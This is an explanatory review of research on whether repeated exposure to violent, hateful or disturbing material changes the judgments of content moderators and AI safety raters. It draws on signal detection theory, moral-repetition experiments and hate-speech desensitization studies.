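# Cumulative exposure to disturbing content and the judgments of moderators and safety raters

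## What moderators and safety raters judge, and how a judgment can shift

Content moderators review users' posts, images and videos and decide whether they break a platform's rules. Safety raters label the outputs of AI models, or the prompts people type into them, as harmful or acceptable, and developers use those labels to train and test the models. Red-teamers try to get harmful output from a model so that the developer can record the failure and fix it. People in all three jobs may spend months or years looking at violent, sexual and hateful material.

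Most writing on exposure to disturbing content concerns the workers' health, but the exposure might also change what they judge harmful. A moderator who has watched hundreds of beatings could start to let the milder ones through. Or they could begin to see threats that a newcomer would not, or make more mistakes of both kinds, missing harmful content and flagging harmless content. A moderator who sleeps badly and dreads going to work might also label exactly as before. Harm to the worker, a fading emotional response and a change in judgment can each occur without the others, so a finding about one is weak evidence about the rest.

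### What arrives in the queue

Paid moderators mostly work through queues. *Invisible workers, hidden dangers* (Spence, DeMarco and Martellozzo) describes how a moderator decides what to do with each flagged item and gets the next one as soon as the decision is in. Many of the hundreds of videos a moderator may see in a day are benign, but some queues are far worse. *The Psychological Well-Being of Content Moderators*, a review by Steiger, Bharucha and colleagues (2021), cites press reports of one queue that held only violent and extremist material and another of child abuse videos. Two people with the same job title and years of service can therefore have had very different exposure, which is a problem for studies that measure exposure in years.

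Human reviewers also see a heavily selected sample of what people post. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, ranks items for human review by how severe they are, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break a rule. Its reviewers used to spend the vast majority of their time on users' reports, many of them trivial or groundless. Software now decides most of the clear cases, and reviewers get the severe, novel and ambiguous ones.

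That change sped up in 2026. In March, Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* set out a phased move to AI-first enforcement in which people keep the most complex and high-impact decisions. In June, *Meta Reported to Be Replacing Human Reviewers with AI* (2026), from the Chinese news site Ifeng Technology, relayed a *Financial Times* report that large language models had taken over about half of the company's human review requests that year. Meta employees have since described teams at two-thirds or half of their former size (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). TikTok is making similar cuts (Elton, 2026, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*). The remaining moderators probably see a harder and nastier mix of items than their predecessors did, which may explain any difference between their labels and those of five years ago.

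### From a written policy to a label

A moderator usually chooses only between leaving a post up and taking it down, with the option of passing it to a specialist. The decision can be easy. Meta's *How review teams work* gives the example of an image containing adult nudity, which a reviewer can judge just by looking at it. Bullying is harder to judge because the reviewer needs to know something about the relationship between the people involved.

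Companies try to write rules that leave little room for personal reaction. In one case, Meta told the Oversight Board, the body that reviews its content decisions, that it prefers reviewers not to infer a user's intent because doing so introduces subjectivity and bias. Meta's policy on dangerous individuals and organizations is to remove a post by default if its intent is unclear. In the same case, Meta could not explain why two reviewers had wrongly removed a post. Reviewers classify the violation but do not have to record their reasons. The pattern of a moderator's decisions is therefore almost the only evidence of whether their standards have shifted.

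The standards that safety raters work from vary widely in detail. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a benchmark of culturally sensitive prompts from six Asian locales, has one of the fuller procedures. Each prompt pairs a short text with an image, and three raters judge each model response. They look at the prompt, read the response, complete a quality checklist, choose Safe, Unsafe or Unsure, and then judge cultural appropriateness separately. They also grade the severity of a violation on a five-point scale, and can consult written standards for borderline cases. In *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026), three trained experts worked from a written specification for each narrow type of harm, and the researchers treated the majority label as correct.

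Other projects leave much more to the rater's judgment. *SimBench* (2025) reproduces the question from DICES, in which 173 people in the United States and India rated 990 hostile conversations with a chatbot. The rater decides whether the last reply seems unsafe "for any reason" and answers yes, no or unsure. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators placed prompts on a four-point scale from completely safe to completely harmful. The researchers did not define the two middle categories, and later merged all four into safe and harmful.

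Safety rating closely resembles moderation. In both, a person applies a standard to a stream of items and gives each a coarse label, which may then be used to train software, as Meta does with its reviewers' decisions. But a rater of AI responses judges the reply, with the prompt as context, so a vile request followed by a polite refusal should be labeled Safe. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* that some raters mistakenly label the whole exchange. Because the label applies only to the reply, a rater can read a great deal of disturbing text and correctly mark most items safe, which makes a count of "unsafe" labels a poor measure of exposure. Moderators more often face recordings of real acts with real victims. Where three raters label every item independently, a majority vote reduces the effect of a shift in one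 rater's judgment, but not of a shift that all three share.

### Threshold and discrimination

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed in the 1940s and 1950s, distinguishes changes in a reviewer's threshold from changes in their discrimination. The theory assumes that each item gives the reviewer an impression of how severe it is, and that the reviewer flags whatever exceeds some level. That level is the threshold, called the criterion in the theory. Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "dee-prime," is how well the reviewer's impressions separate violating items from acceptable ones, regardless of where the threshold is.

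Suppose impressions of severity are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 for acceptable items and 2 for violating items. The distance between the averages, called d′, is 2, as in Stanislaw and Todorov's (1999) *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*. A threshold of 1.0 is midway between the two averages.

| Reviewer | Threshold | d′ | Violations caught | Acceptable items wrongly flagged | All labels correct, if half the items violate |
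|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.0 | 2.0 | 84% | 16% | 84% |
| More lenient | 1.3 | 2.0 | 76% | 10% | 83% |
| Stricter | 0.7 | 2.0 | 90% | 24% | 83% |
| Less discriminating | 0.75 | 1.5 | 77% | 23% | 77% |

The lenient reviewer and the less discriminating one catch almost the same share of violations, 76% and 77%, so a manager who looked only at missed violations could not tell them apart. They differ on acceptable items, where the lenient reviewer now makes fewer mistaken flags than before and the less discriminating reviewer makes more.

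With both error rates in hand, one can work backwards to the threshold and d′. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021), a paper on methods from inside a large technology company, does this for people who label posts for bullying. Let FPR be the share of acceptable items that the reviewer flags, FNR the share of violations that the reviewer misses, and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Then:

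threshold = Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR)

d′ = threshold − Φ⁻¹(FNR)

For the lenient reviewer, a 10% rate of wrongful flags puts the threshold at about 1.3. Missing 24% of violations gives Φ⁻¹(0.24), or about −0.7, so d′ is 1.3 + 0.7 = 2.0 and discrimination has not changed. The reviewer in the last row wrongly flags 23% of acceptable content and misses 23% of violations, which gives a threshold of about 0.75 and a d′ of about 1.5.

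The accuracy figures that employers use are a poor way to detect a shift toward leniency. Spence and colleagues report that companies expect moderators to agree with a manager or other quality assessor 95% of the time. In the example, the lenient reviewer misses 50% more violations than before, but overall accuracy drops by only one percentage point. If only one item in ten breaks the rules, accuracy rises with leniency, from 84% to 89%, because the reviewer makes fewer mistakes on the acceptable items, which make up most of the queue.

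The same problem occurs in factories, where quality inspectors often detect fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, the usual cause is a change in the inspectors' threshold for calling an item faulty, rather than tiredness making them worse at telling faulty items from good ones. They say the remedies for a changed threshold would fail if the inspectors' ability to tell the items apart had declined.

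The theory has limits that matter for moderators in particular. d′ is independent of a reviewer's threshold only if both groups of items follow normal distributions with the same spread. Researchers can test that assumption with graded ratings but not with yes-or-no labels. *Fairness On The Ground* adds that the estimates go wrong when a queue contains a separate cluster of ambiguous items. Those are the items that automation leaves to people. A careful reviewer may also have a low d′ because the items are hard. Finally, the calculation needs a right answer for every item, which the paper takes from an expert in the written policy. If the experts look at the same material all day, their thresholds could shift along with everyone else's, and an audit against their labels would not detect the shift.

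A scale with four categories has three thresholds between them. *Paved with True Intents* merged its four categories into safe and harmful, which kept only the middle threshold. If a rater began to label prompts "uncertain harmful" that they would earlier have labeled "completely harmful", the merged data would not show the shift.

### The psychological and clinical terms

Emotional desensitization is a weaker emotional response to material after repeated exposure. Sensitization is a stronger response after exposure, and it includes heightened alertness to threat. A contrast effect makes an item seem milder after severe items and more severe after mild ones. Because this effect depends on what the reviewer has just seen, it could in principle come and go within an afternoon, however long the reviewer has been in the job.

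The clinical terms describe harm to the worker. Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) is a psychiatric diagnosis that requires exposure to actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence, followed by more than a month of intrusive memories or nightmares, avoidance of reminders, more negative moods and beliefs, and a state of high alert. Under the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, exposure through a screen counts only if it is part of the person's work, so a moderator can qualify where an ordinary viewer of the same video would not. Secondary traumatic stress means PTSD-like symptoms that come from seeing or hearing of other people's trauma. Spence and colleagues list two related terms that writers often use interchangeably with it: vicarious trauma, which also involves a changed view of oneself and the world, and compassion fatigue, which is exhaustion from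 constant empathy.

Burnout is exhaustion, detachment and a reduced sense of effectiveness caused by chronic stress at work. Steiger and colleagues quote a narrower usage that ties it to continual exposure to traumatic material, but they also describe volume quotas and constant accuracy checks as separate sources of stress. Those pressures could burn out someone who reviews only spam, so a link between burnout and poor labels would not by itself show that disturbing content was the cause.

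### Why numbness need not change a decision

Numbness would make a reviewer more lenient only if the reviewer used feelings as evidence about the item. Under many rules, feelings are not used this way. A reviewer who feels nothing at the sight of a naked body can still see that it is naked. But a reviewer who must decide how graphic a wound is, or whether a joke amounts to bullying, may well consult a gut reaction, and the decision could change as that reaction fades.

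The effect of numbness would depend on how the reaction fades. If every item comes to feel 0.3 standard deviations milder and the reviewer's threshold stays the same, the labels are the same as if the threshold had risen by that amount. No analysis of yes-or-no labels can distinguish the two. If reactions to the worst items fade more than reactions to mild ones, the two groups feel more alike, and the reviewer becomes worse at telling them apart. A reviewer who notices the change may also compensate for it. Numbness might even improve judgments if a calmer reviewer watches a video to the end and notices details that an upset one would skip.

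### Why a moved threshold is not automatically an error

New reviewers have to learn the right threshold for flagging content. According to Meta's *How review teams are trained*, they spend at least 80 hours with a live instructor, practice on a copy of the review system, and get a report on where they apply the policies well and where they need more practice. Coaching, refresher sessions and policy updates continue after that. Microsoft's *Reviewer training* describes similar coaching, along with periodic checks for consistency. A recruit who flagged too much at first and learned from the correction will look more lenient six months later. That recruit will also have had six months of exposure, and no one can tell from the labels alone whether training or exposure caused the change. Policies also change often, sometimes with little notice, so the correct threshold changes too.

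The best threshold also depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If a missed violation is c times as bad as a wrongful removal, *Fairness On The Ground* shows that total harm is lowest when the reviewer flags every item whose probability of violating exceeds 1/(1 + c). In the worked example, where half the items violate, the best threshold is 1.0 if the two errors are equally bad, 0.7 if a miss is about 1.8 times as bad, and 1.3 if a miss is a little over half as bad. A moderator who moves from 1.0 to 0.7 after seeing what missed abuse leads to may have become oversensitive or may have gained a better idea of the stakes, and the error rates can't show which.

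The best threshold also changes with the mix of items. If violations grow from 50% to 70% of the queue and the two errors remain equally bad, it falls from 1.0 to about 0.6, because any doubtful item is now more likely to be a violation. A reviewer who adapts sensibly to a worse queue should therefore become more willing to flag items, whereas a contrast effect would make the same reviewer less willing.

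Severity has no agreed true value. In *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in eight countries about 66 types of harmful content. Participants stated how large a fine each type deserved and how much the company should spend to remove it immediately. No two countries produced the same ranking. They largely agreed on the worst and most trivial types, and disagreed most in the middle of the range, where a reviewer's threshold falls. The sale of marijuana showed the widest spread, and depictions of self-injury differed by 45 places between the countries that ranked them highest and lowest. Some of this disagreement is surely noise, because each type got only about 100 ratings per country and participants were responding to one-line descriptions.

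Written standards reduce disagreement but do not eliminate it. Meta concedes in *Helping reviewers make the right calls* that two reviewers would always agree only in theory, and that judgments vary where a policy is not prescriptive enough. The raters for *Pluralis v0.1* all had written standards. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, they scored above 0.9 in Bangladesh and Singapore but between 0.35 and 0.65 in Taiwan, Pakistan and India. In Korea, agreement was above 0.9 for prompts in English and about 0.5 for prompts in Korean, though different people rated the two sets.

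Oesterling and colleagues trace disagreement among raters to three causes: a rater misunderstands the task or performs it badly, the policy is ambiguous, or raters hold different values. Only the first is clearly an error. For example, a ban on "offensive language" does not settle whether quoting a slur in a lesson counts, so a rater who changes their answer to that question has not become worse at the job.

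### What each process predicts

Drift here means a systematic change over time in the labels a reviewer gives to comparable items. The items must be comparable because a change in the mix of items in the queue can also change the labels, even if the reviewer's judgment stays the same. The definitions above lead to the following expectations, none of which is yet a finding.

| Process | Expected change in labels |
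|---|---|
| Emotional desensitization | Looser where reviewers go by feeling; less accurate if feelings fade unevenly; otherwise none |
| Sensitization | Stricter |
| Contrast effect | Looser after severe items, stricter after mild ones |
| Secondary traumatic stress or PTSD | Stricter if alertness to threat dominates; less accurate if the reviewer looks away or cannot concentrate |
| Burnout | Less accurate, through haste or inattention |
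| Learning the policy | More accurate, with the threshold moving either way toward the policy's own |

Several of these effects can act on one person at once. If a run of severe videos makes a moderator more lenient while months of such videos make them more watchful, their judgments may show no net change. A team's average can also stay the same when half its reviewers become more lenient and the other half stricter.

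## Experiments on repeated accounts of wrongdoing

People condemn a wrongdoing slightly less when they have read about it before, which psychologists call the moral-repetition effect. The experiments are useful here because they measure judgment directly.

Participants first see some accounts of wrongdoing, such as headlines, from a larger set, usually while answering a filler question such as how interesting each one is. Later they rate how unethical the acts are in the whole set, including both familiar and new accounts. The researchers vary which accounts each person sees first, so one that is familiar to one participant is new to another. This prevents familiar accounts from getting milder ratings just because they describe milder acts.

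### Fake news, labeled as fake

In *Misinformation and Morality*, Effron and Raj (2020) first found the effect in judgments about spreading false stories. They took 12 fabricated headlines about American politics from a fact-checking website. In their first experiment, 138 participants saw six of the headlines four times each, rating them on qualities such as how funny or well written they were. The researchers then warned participants that none of the events had happened, and asked how unethical and how acceptable it would be to publish each of the 12 headlines. On a combined scale from 0 to 100, new headlines averaged 70.4 and familiar ones 66.4.

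The warning addressed the possibility that participants condemned familiar headlines less because they believed them more. Repetition makes statements seem truer, which psychologists call the illusory-truth effect, and people probably see less wrong in publishing a story they believe. After the warning, participants rated familiar headlines about as accurate as new ones but still condemned them less.

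A later experiment with 296 people left the warning out. This time, participants rated familiar headlines about 5 points more accurate than new ones and 4.6 points less unethical to share. When Effron and Raj adjusted for how accurate, likeable and popular participants found the headlines, 2.0 of those 4.6 points remained. Belief may well explain part of the effect when nobody has told people what is false, but it does not seem to explain all of it.

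A single earlier viewing lowered ratings. Among 796 people who had seen half of the headlines once before, the average rating was 75.7 for those headlines and 77.1 for new ones.

Effron and Raj also found that participants in their first experiment were slightly less inclined to block or unfollow an acquaintance who posted a familiar headline than one who posted a new headline (2.29 against 2.47 on a seven-point scale). In the later experiment, 296 people each chose four headlines to show to future participants, on average 2.25 familiar ones and 1.75 new ones. Both differences are small, and the first concerns only what people said they would do, though blocking someone is about as close to taking down a post as anything measured in these experiments.

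### Two weeks of text messages

In *The moral repetition effect* (2022), Effron asked participants to judge the deeds described in headlines, not the ethics of publishing them. Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023), in *Repeatedly encountered descriptions of wrongdoing seem more true but less unethical*, report that participants in two of those experiments rated familiar deeds about 3 points less unethical than new ones. In another, which compared one, two and six viewings, judgments softened between the first and second viewings but not detectably between the second and sixth.

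In all of these experiments, only minutes separated the viewings from each other and from the final rating. Pillai and colleagues wanted to know whether the effect would persist in ordinary life, where people are distracted and days may pass before they see a story again. Emotional responses can recover after a break, so the effect might well have disappeared.

For 15 days, the researchers texted participants five headlines a day, one every two hours from 11 a.m. to 7 p.m. Participants earned five cents each time they replied with how interesting they found the headline. The headlines being tested were false reports of corporate wrongdoing with the companies' names removed, such as a flight attendant slapping a crying baby or a company's headphones exploding in a man's ear. The other headlines each day were true.

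On day 16, a sample of 607 adults in the United States rated 16 of the false headlines, eight familiar and eight new. Counting this last survey, they had seen two of the familiar headlines twice, two four times, two eight times and two 16 times.

On average, participants rated familiar wrongdoings 79.4 out of 100 for unethicality and new ones 80.9. The statistical model estimated the drop at 1.43 points, about half of what Effron had found in the laboratory. The standardized effect, d<sub>z</sub>, which is the average difference divided by how much the difference varies from person to person, was 0.12, against 0.25 in the laboratory. The gaps between viewings may have weakened the effect, but the procedures differed in other ways. For example, Pillai and colleagues warned participants that they might have seen some of the headlines before, while participants in the earlier experiments were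 not warned.

Participants do not seem to have adjusted their answers to fit the hypothesis. When the researchers asked what the study was about, only three of the 607 mentioned a link between exposure and moral judgment, and another 14 mentioned desensitization or changing feelings.

### Anger and unusualness

The final survey also asked how angry each act made participants feel and how unusual it seemed. Pillai and colleagues used the answers to estimate how repetition led to milder judgments. Familiar acts made people about 2.1 points less angry, and each one-point drop in anger went with a rating 0.47 points less severe. Multiplying the two gives a drop in severity of about 1 point through anger, or roughly two-thirds of the total drop.

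Familiar acts also seemed 1.5 points less unusual. This accounted for another quarter of a point, perhaps because people mistake familiar behavior for common behavior, which they find more acceptable. Effron's earlier experiments had given inconsistent results on whether seeming less unusual has this effect.

The anger result fits emotional desensitization, and it is the best evidence in these studies that a fading emotion can make a judgment less severe. But the researchers controlled only how often people saw a headline, not how angry they felt. Participants gave both ratings in the same survey, and someone who had come to think an act less serious might report less anger for that reason. The drop in anger was also small, about two points on a 100-point scale after as many as 16 viewings.

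Repeated headlines also seemed truer, averaging 51.1 out of 100 for truth, compared with 47.3 for new ones. Other researchers have tested how repetition affects belief among working moderators.

### Sixteen views, and then ten thousand

More viewings made judgments milder, but each added less than the one before. A logarithmic curve fitted the ratings better than either a straight line or a single drop after the first viewing:

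predicted unethicality = 80.82 − 0.80 × ln(number of views)

The formula predicts a rating of 80.8 for a new headline, which has one view, because the natural logarithm of 1 is zero. For 16 views, the logarithm is 2.77, and multiplying it by the slope of 0.80 gives a drop of 2.2 points, to 78.6. Each doubling of views lowers the predicted rating by about 0.55 points, whether from one to two or from eight to 16. Given the uncertainty in the slope, the drop at 16 views could plausibly be from 1.0 to 3.5 points.

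There is little reason to trust the formula at a moderator's workload, where it would predict a drop of 5.5 points after a thousand views and 7.4 points after ten thousand.

The formula is logarithmic, so it never levels off, but people's judgments may, and the experiment could not have shown where. It had an 80% chance of detecting an overall difference of 1.4 points between familiar and new headlines, so it had little chance of detecting the half-point difference that the formula predicts between eight and 16 views. The data would look much the same whether judgments kept changing after eight views or stopped.

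The number of views was also confounded with how recent they were. Participants had seen every 16-view headline the day before the survey, while some of the four-view headlines had last appeared on day 12. Part of the apparent effect of more views could be due to more recent views.

A more basic problem is that the formula counts views of a single headline. A moderator who has reviewed ten thousand different videos may have seen most of them only once, and for those videos the formula predicts no drop.

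### When repetition signals outrage

Brady and Effron (2025), in *Affective and cognitive underpinnings of moral condemnation*, proposed that hearing about an act of wrongdoing from several sources has two opposing effects on judgment. It dulls the emotional response, which should reduce condemnation, but it also suggests that the act is infamous and that many other people may be angry about it, which should increase condemnation. The net result depends on which effect is stronger.

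The researchers tested the idea in five preregistered experiments with 3,939 participants. People read about corporate transgressions in accounts that appeared to come from three different news outlets or three different individuals. In the first two experiments, they measured participants' emotional reactions, inferences of infamy and moral judgments, and found statistical support for both processes.

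When the two competed, fading emotion mostly had the larger effect. The online supplement to *Affective And Cognitive Underpinnings of Moral Condemnation* reports two additional experiments. In one, 1,003 people in the United Kingdom rated repeated transgressions 1.9 points less unethical than new ones. The researchers left out questions about emotion in case they drew attention to it, so the effect does not depend on asking people how they feel. In the other, 807 people saw Facebook-style posts of the same headline from different users, and the drop was 3.1 points.

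The second of these experiments also asked half the participants to imagine that friends, coworkers or strangers would see their ratings. Brady and Effron expected an audience to shrink the effect. The drop was instead larger with the imagined audience (3.9 points) than without it (2.3 points), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. An imaginary audience is a weak substitute for a quality assessor who checks a moderator's decisions, but the result gives no reason to think that being watched protects against the effect of repetition.

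Experiment 3 tried to strengthen the sense of infamy by telling participants that each repeated transgression had drawn more than a million negative reactions. According to the abstract as reprinted by Lewis (2025), in *Normalizing*, repetition still dulled emotional reactions but "no longer reduced moral condemnation." This matters for anyone who wants to infer judgments from feelings, because people felt less without becoming more lenient on average.

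The explanation is less certain than the result. Brady and Effron think that infamy offset the fading emotion. But as the supplement describes it, the mediation analysis for this experiment includes emotion and unusualness but not infamy, so the offset is an inference from the overall pattern. Participants who see a million angry reactions also learn directly what other people think, which they wouldn't learn from repetition alone.

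Brady and Effron also compared their results with Effron's 2022 experiments, in which repeated accounts had no source attached. If infamy works against the effect, repetition from several sources should soften judgments less than repetition without a source. On average it did, though the difference only just reached significance. In the experiment with Facebook-style posts, the drop was almost the same as in the earlier work (3.09 points against 3.11).

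A moderator who keeps seeing the same video in the queue might conclude that the public is furious about it, or that colleagues keep deciding to leave it up.

### Results from other research groups

Effron is an author of all the work described so far, so independent tests matter. In *Replicability and generalizability of the repeated exposure effect on moral condemnation*, Orchinik, Bhui and Rand (2025) returned to Effron and Raj's original question with a newer and larger set of false headlines. Their study was a registered report, meaning a journal reviewed the plan before they collected their data. The original finding clearly replicated, with repetition again reducing condemnation of the falsehoods.

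Orchinik and colleagues also tested whether asking people to judge a headline's accuracy changes the effect of repetition. *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure* describes earlier work in which repetition made statements seem truer if people had first rated how interesting the statements were, but not if they had first rated how truthful they were. People who keep accuracy in mind may also stay indignant about lies. Orchinik and colleagues found insufficient evidence either way, so it remains open whether a reviewer who checks every post for accuracy would be less affected by repetition than someone scrolling for amusement.

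Mattavelli, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *True and Moral by Repetition*, moved further from the original material by using 40 flattering stereotypes, such as that women are nurturing. They showed participants half of the stereotypes for two seconds each and explained why judging people by stereotypes is harmful. The 90 participants then rated how wrong it would be to apply each stereotype to a new member of the group. Familiar stereotypes averaged 42.1 out of 100 and unseen ones 44.2. This was modest evidence, since the researchers calculated that the data were about 2.4 times as likely if the effect existed as if it did not.

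| Experiment | People | Earlier viewings | Drop in condemnation (points out of 100) | d<sub>z</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effron and Raj, labeled fake news | 138 | 4 | 3.8 | 0.26 |
| Effron and Raj, labeled fake news | 796 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.15 |
| Effron and Raj, unlabeled fake news | 296 | 4 | 4.6 | 0.28 |
| Pillai and colleagues, texted headlines | 607 | 1 to 15 | 1.4 | 0.12 |
| Brady and Effron's supplement, news outlets | 1,003 | 2 | 1.9 | 0.11 |
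| Brady and Effron's supplement, social media users | 807 | 2 | 3.1 | 0.15 |
| Mattavelli and colleagues, stereotypes | 90 | 1 | 2.1 | 0.27 |

*The drops are estimates from statistical models, except for the stereotypes, where the figure is the difference between the averages.*

The effect is small and in the same direction in every study. Its size has no obvious relation to the number of viewings across studies, but the materials and questions differ too much for that to mean much.

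### From headlines to a moderation queue

For moderators, the main question is whether exposure changes how they judge new items. Researchers cannot test this with the moral-repetition design, because they compare each participant's ratings of familiar items with the same person's ratings of new ones. If two weeks of corporate scandals made people more tolerant of corporate scandals in general, ratings of familiar and new headlines would fall equally, and the difference between them would stay the same. To detect such a shift, researchers would need a second group with no earlier exposure to rate the same new headlines.

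There is some evidence that the effect extends beyond exact copies. Pillai and colleagues predicted that people would get used to a wrongdoing even if they read different descriptions of it. In Brady and Effron's experiments with news outlets, participants saw up to three versions of the headline about each transgression, and repetition still softened their judgments. This resembles a moderator seeing several posts about one assault. None of these researchers tested whether people get used to one assault by watching others.

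A drop in how unusual an act seems might carry over to different acts of the same kind more easily than a drop in anger does. Someone who reviews beatings all day could come to think of beatings as common, even if every video shows a different one. But in the text-message experiment, perceived unusualness explained less of the effect of repetition than anger did, and the survey asked only about the particular acts in the headlines.

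The results also don't measure how well people tell violations from acceptable content. All the headlines that participants rated described wrongdoing or, in Effron and Raj's experiments, false stories. With no acceptable items in the set, there is no way to calculate the rate of wrongful flags or d′. If only familiar items seem milder, a moderator might let through a video seen last week and remove an equally violent new one, which would make the moderator a little more lenient on repeats and a little less consistent overall.

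The material is much milder than the worst of what moderators see. Participants considered the acts serious, with ratings near 80, but reading that headphones exploded in a man's ear is very different from watching someone die. Graphic video could numb people faster than text does, or it could make them more alert to threat, which a headline about a company is unlikely to do. The experiments do not show which would happen.

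Even if the effect did carry over at full size, it would change few decisions. In the supplement's two experiments, ratings had a standard deviation of about 30 points, leaving aside differences between raters, so the drops of 1.9 and 3.1 points are roughly 0.06 and 0.11 standard deviations. The reviewer in the previous section's worked example, who starts by catching 84% of violations, would catch 83% or 81% if every item in the queue were a repeat and seemed milder by those amounts. That change would be very hard to notice in one moderator's work, but on a platform with millions of decisions a day it could still add up to a lot of missed content.

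This calculation assumes that moderators decide by how wrong something feels, which many rules do not call for. Moderators also judge posts rather than the acts the posts describe. Effron and Raj asked whether a headline was unethical to publish, which is closer to moderation than asking about the act itself, but participants gave personal opinions without a rulebook.

Effron and Raj ran one experiment on whether careful reasoning weakens the effect. They told some of their 761 participants to rate headlines quickly, on first instinct. Others had to ignore their gut feelings and type two reasons before each rating. Repetition lowered condemnation by 2.8 points in the first group and 1.4 in the second. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant in the main analysis, but it became significant when the researchers dropped the headlines that participants had mistaken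 for true.

Policy review partly resembles both conditions, because a written rule pushes reviewers to look for reasons and a long queue pushes them to decide quickly.

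## Experiments and surveys on repeated exposure to hate speech

Research on hate speech comes closer to a moderator's situation than the headline experiments do. Some researchers have asked two groups, only one of which had just read hateful comments, to judge the same new statements. This comparison can reveal a general change in standards, but the results conflict. In some experiments people found hate speech less offensive after exposure to it, and in one large experiment they also became more willing to delete it.

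### Five hateful comments

The best-known evidence comes from Poland. *Exposure to hate speech increases prejudice through desensitization* (Soral, Bilewicz and Winiewski, 2018) reports two surveys and an experiment. In the first survey, 1,007 adults said how often they came across hate speech against Muslims or against gay men and lesbians, and rated the offensiveness of six abusive statements about these groups from 1 to 7. As a standard measure of prejudice, they were also asked whether they would accept a member of the group as a coworker, a neighbor or part of the family. People who encountered hate speech more often found the statements less offensive, and people who found them less offensive were more prejudiced. A survey of 682 people aged 16 to 18 about refugees found a similar pattern.

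Neither survey can show that exposure came first, and prejudice could produce both the exposure and the mild ratings. Pacific Standard's *How Hate Speech Boosts Bigotry and Intolerance* points out that prejudiced people may see more hate because of the people they associate with online. They may also find it less offensive because they agree with it. In *Four eyes, two truths*, Kirchmair, Koban and Matthes (2024) found in a two-wave Austrian survey that anti-migrant attitudes predicted lower severity ratings for hate against immigrants.

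Self-reported exposure has another flaw that biases results in the opposite direction. People who do not find a comment hateful will not count it when a survey asks how much hate they encounter, so the least sensitive respondents can appear to be the least exposed. The true link could be stronger or weaker than the one found in the surveys.

The causal claim rests on the experiment, which had 76 participants, all students. They judged the design and readability of five web pages from discussion forums. For half of the students, one of the five comments on each page was hate speech, so they saw about five hateful comments in all. All the students then rated how offensive they found 15 statements that disparaged various groups. Those who had seen the hateful comments rated the statements as less offensive and scored higher on prejudice.

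According to ISRA's *How Verbal Aggression Transforms Into Prejudice*, a summary from a society of aggression researchers, the experiment "proved the causal effect" of exposure on prejudice. Random assignment justifies a causal reading, but with two groups of about 38 people, the estimate of the effect is very imprecise. An experiment of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about two-thirds of a standard deviation. That would be a very large effect for five comments read while thinking about page design. By comparison, repeated headlines shifted ratings by roughly a tenth of a standard deviation. Small experiments that reach statistical significance tend to overestimate effects, so the true effect is probably smaller than the observed one.

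The ratings also can't show whether participants' threshold for judging an item harmful rose or they became worse at telling harmful items from harmless ones, because, as in the headline experiments, there were no harmless items. A short-lived contrast effect is also possible if the comments on the web pages were nastier than some of the statements.

### Slurs at a pride parade

Larger experiments from the same university, with one of the same researchers, support the 2018 result. In *Reclaimed Homophobic Hate Speech Backfires* (2026), Puchała, Bilewicz and Świderska studied reclaimed slurs, insults that members of a minority use among themselves in a friendly or proud way.

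In the first experiment described in *Reclaimed hate speech backfires by desensitizing listeners, study finds* (Petrova, 2026), 489 heterosexual Polish adults believed they were evaluating software that clarifies conversations recorded in crowded places. Some heard neutral remarks about gay people. Others heard a recording of an anti-gay slur, which the researchers said came from either a pride parade or an unspecified public gathering. All of them then rated new recordings of ordinary anti-gay hate speech.

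Conservatives and moderates who had heard the slur in the pride setting rated the new recordings as less offensive than those who had heard neutral remarks. They also expressed less acceptance of gay people. Liberals showed no significant change. A second experiment, with 242 heterosexual conservatives, replicated the result for conservatives.

These numbers make it much less likely that the result of the experiment with 76 students was due to chance. The finding about liberals is less certain, because a significant effect in one group and a nonsignificant effect in another do not by themselves show that the groups differ. If the difference is real, the same queue could change some moderators' standards but not others', depending on their initial views.

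The result also suggests that acceptable posts can count as exposure, since a moderator who correctly leaves up a friendly use of a slur has still encountered the slur.

The change may come from a belief about social norms, perhaps a mistaken one, rather than from numbness. Petrova reports that the pride setting seemed to signal to conservative listeners that derogatory language about gay people is generally acceptable today. Soral, Liu and Bilewicz (2020) give some support to this explanation in *Media of Contempt*. In their survey of Polish adults, frequent social media users considered anti-Muslim hate speech more normal than did people who got their news from traditional media.

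In the 2018 survey of adolescents, Soral and colleagues tested an explanation based on norms and found that lower sensitivity to hate speech accounted for the results instead. But ISRA describes that explanation as a feeling of "normlessness", which is not the same as a belief that other people accept hate speech. The distinction matters for moderators because they have a written policy, which can correct a mistaken idea of what is acceptable more easily than it can restore lost sensitivity.

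### A weaker response to other people's pain

Pluta, Mazurek and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to hate speech deteriorates neurocognitive mechanisms of the ability to understand others' pain*, tested whether reading hate speech weakens the brain's response to other people's pain. They scanned 30 young Polish adults in two groups of 15. One group read four batches of derogatory comments about Arab and Muslim immigrants, for about 15 minutes in total. The other group read comments about economics, law and politics. Some of these were also rude, but they did not attack a minority, so unpleasant language in general should not explain a difference between the groups.

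After each batch, participants read short stories about men with Polish or Arab names. In half of the stories the man got hurt, for example by cutting his finger. Participants rated their empathy for him from 1 to 4.

The groups differed in the right temporoparietal junction, a brain region that researchers associate with working out what other people think and feel. In people who had read the hateful comments, this region responded less to painful stories than to painless ones, while in the comparison group it responded about equally to both. The pattern was the same whether the man in the story was Polish or Arab. Pluta and colleagues concluded that hate speech causes a general numbing toward others, including members of one's own group.

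The scans do not clearly show a weaker emotional response. Two other regions, the anterior insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, usually respond when people witness pain. Parts of both still responded more to painful stories in each group, and the type of comment had no significant effect there. Activity did change in a region linked to taking another person's perspective, but the conclusion that participants did less perspective-taking is an inference from what that region does in other experiments.

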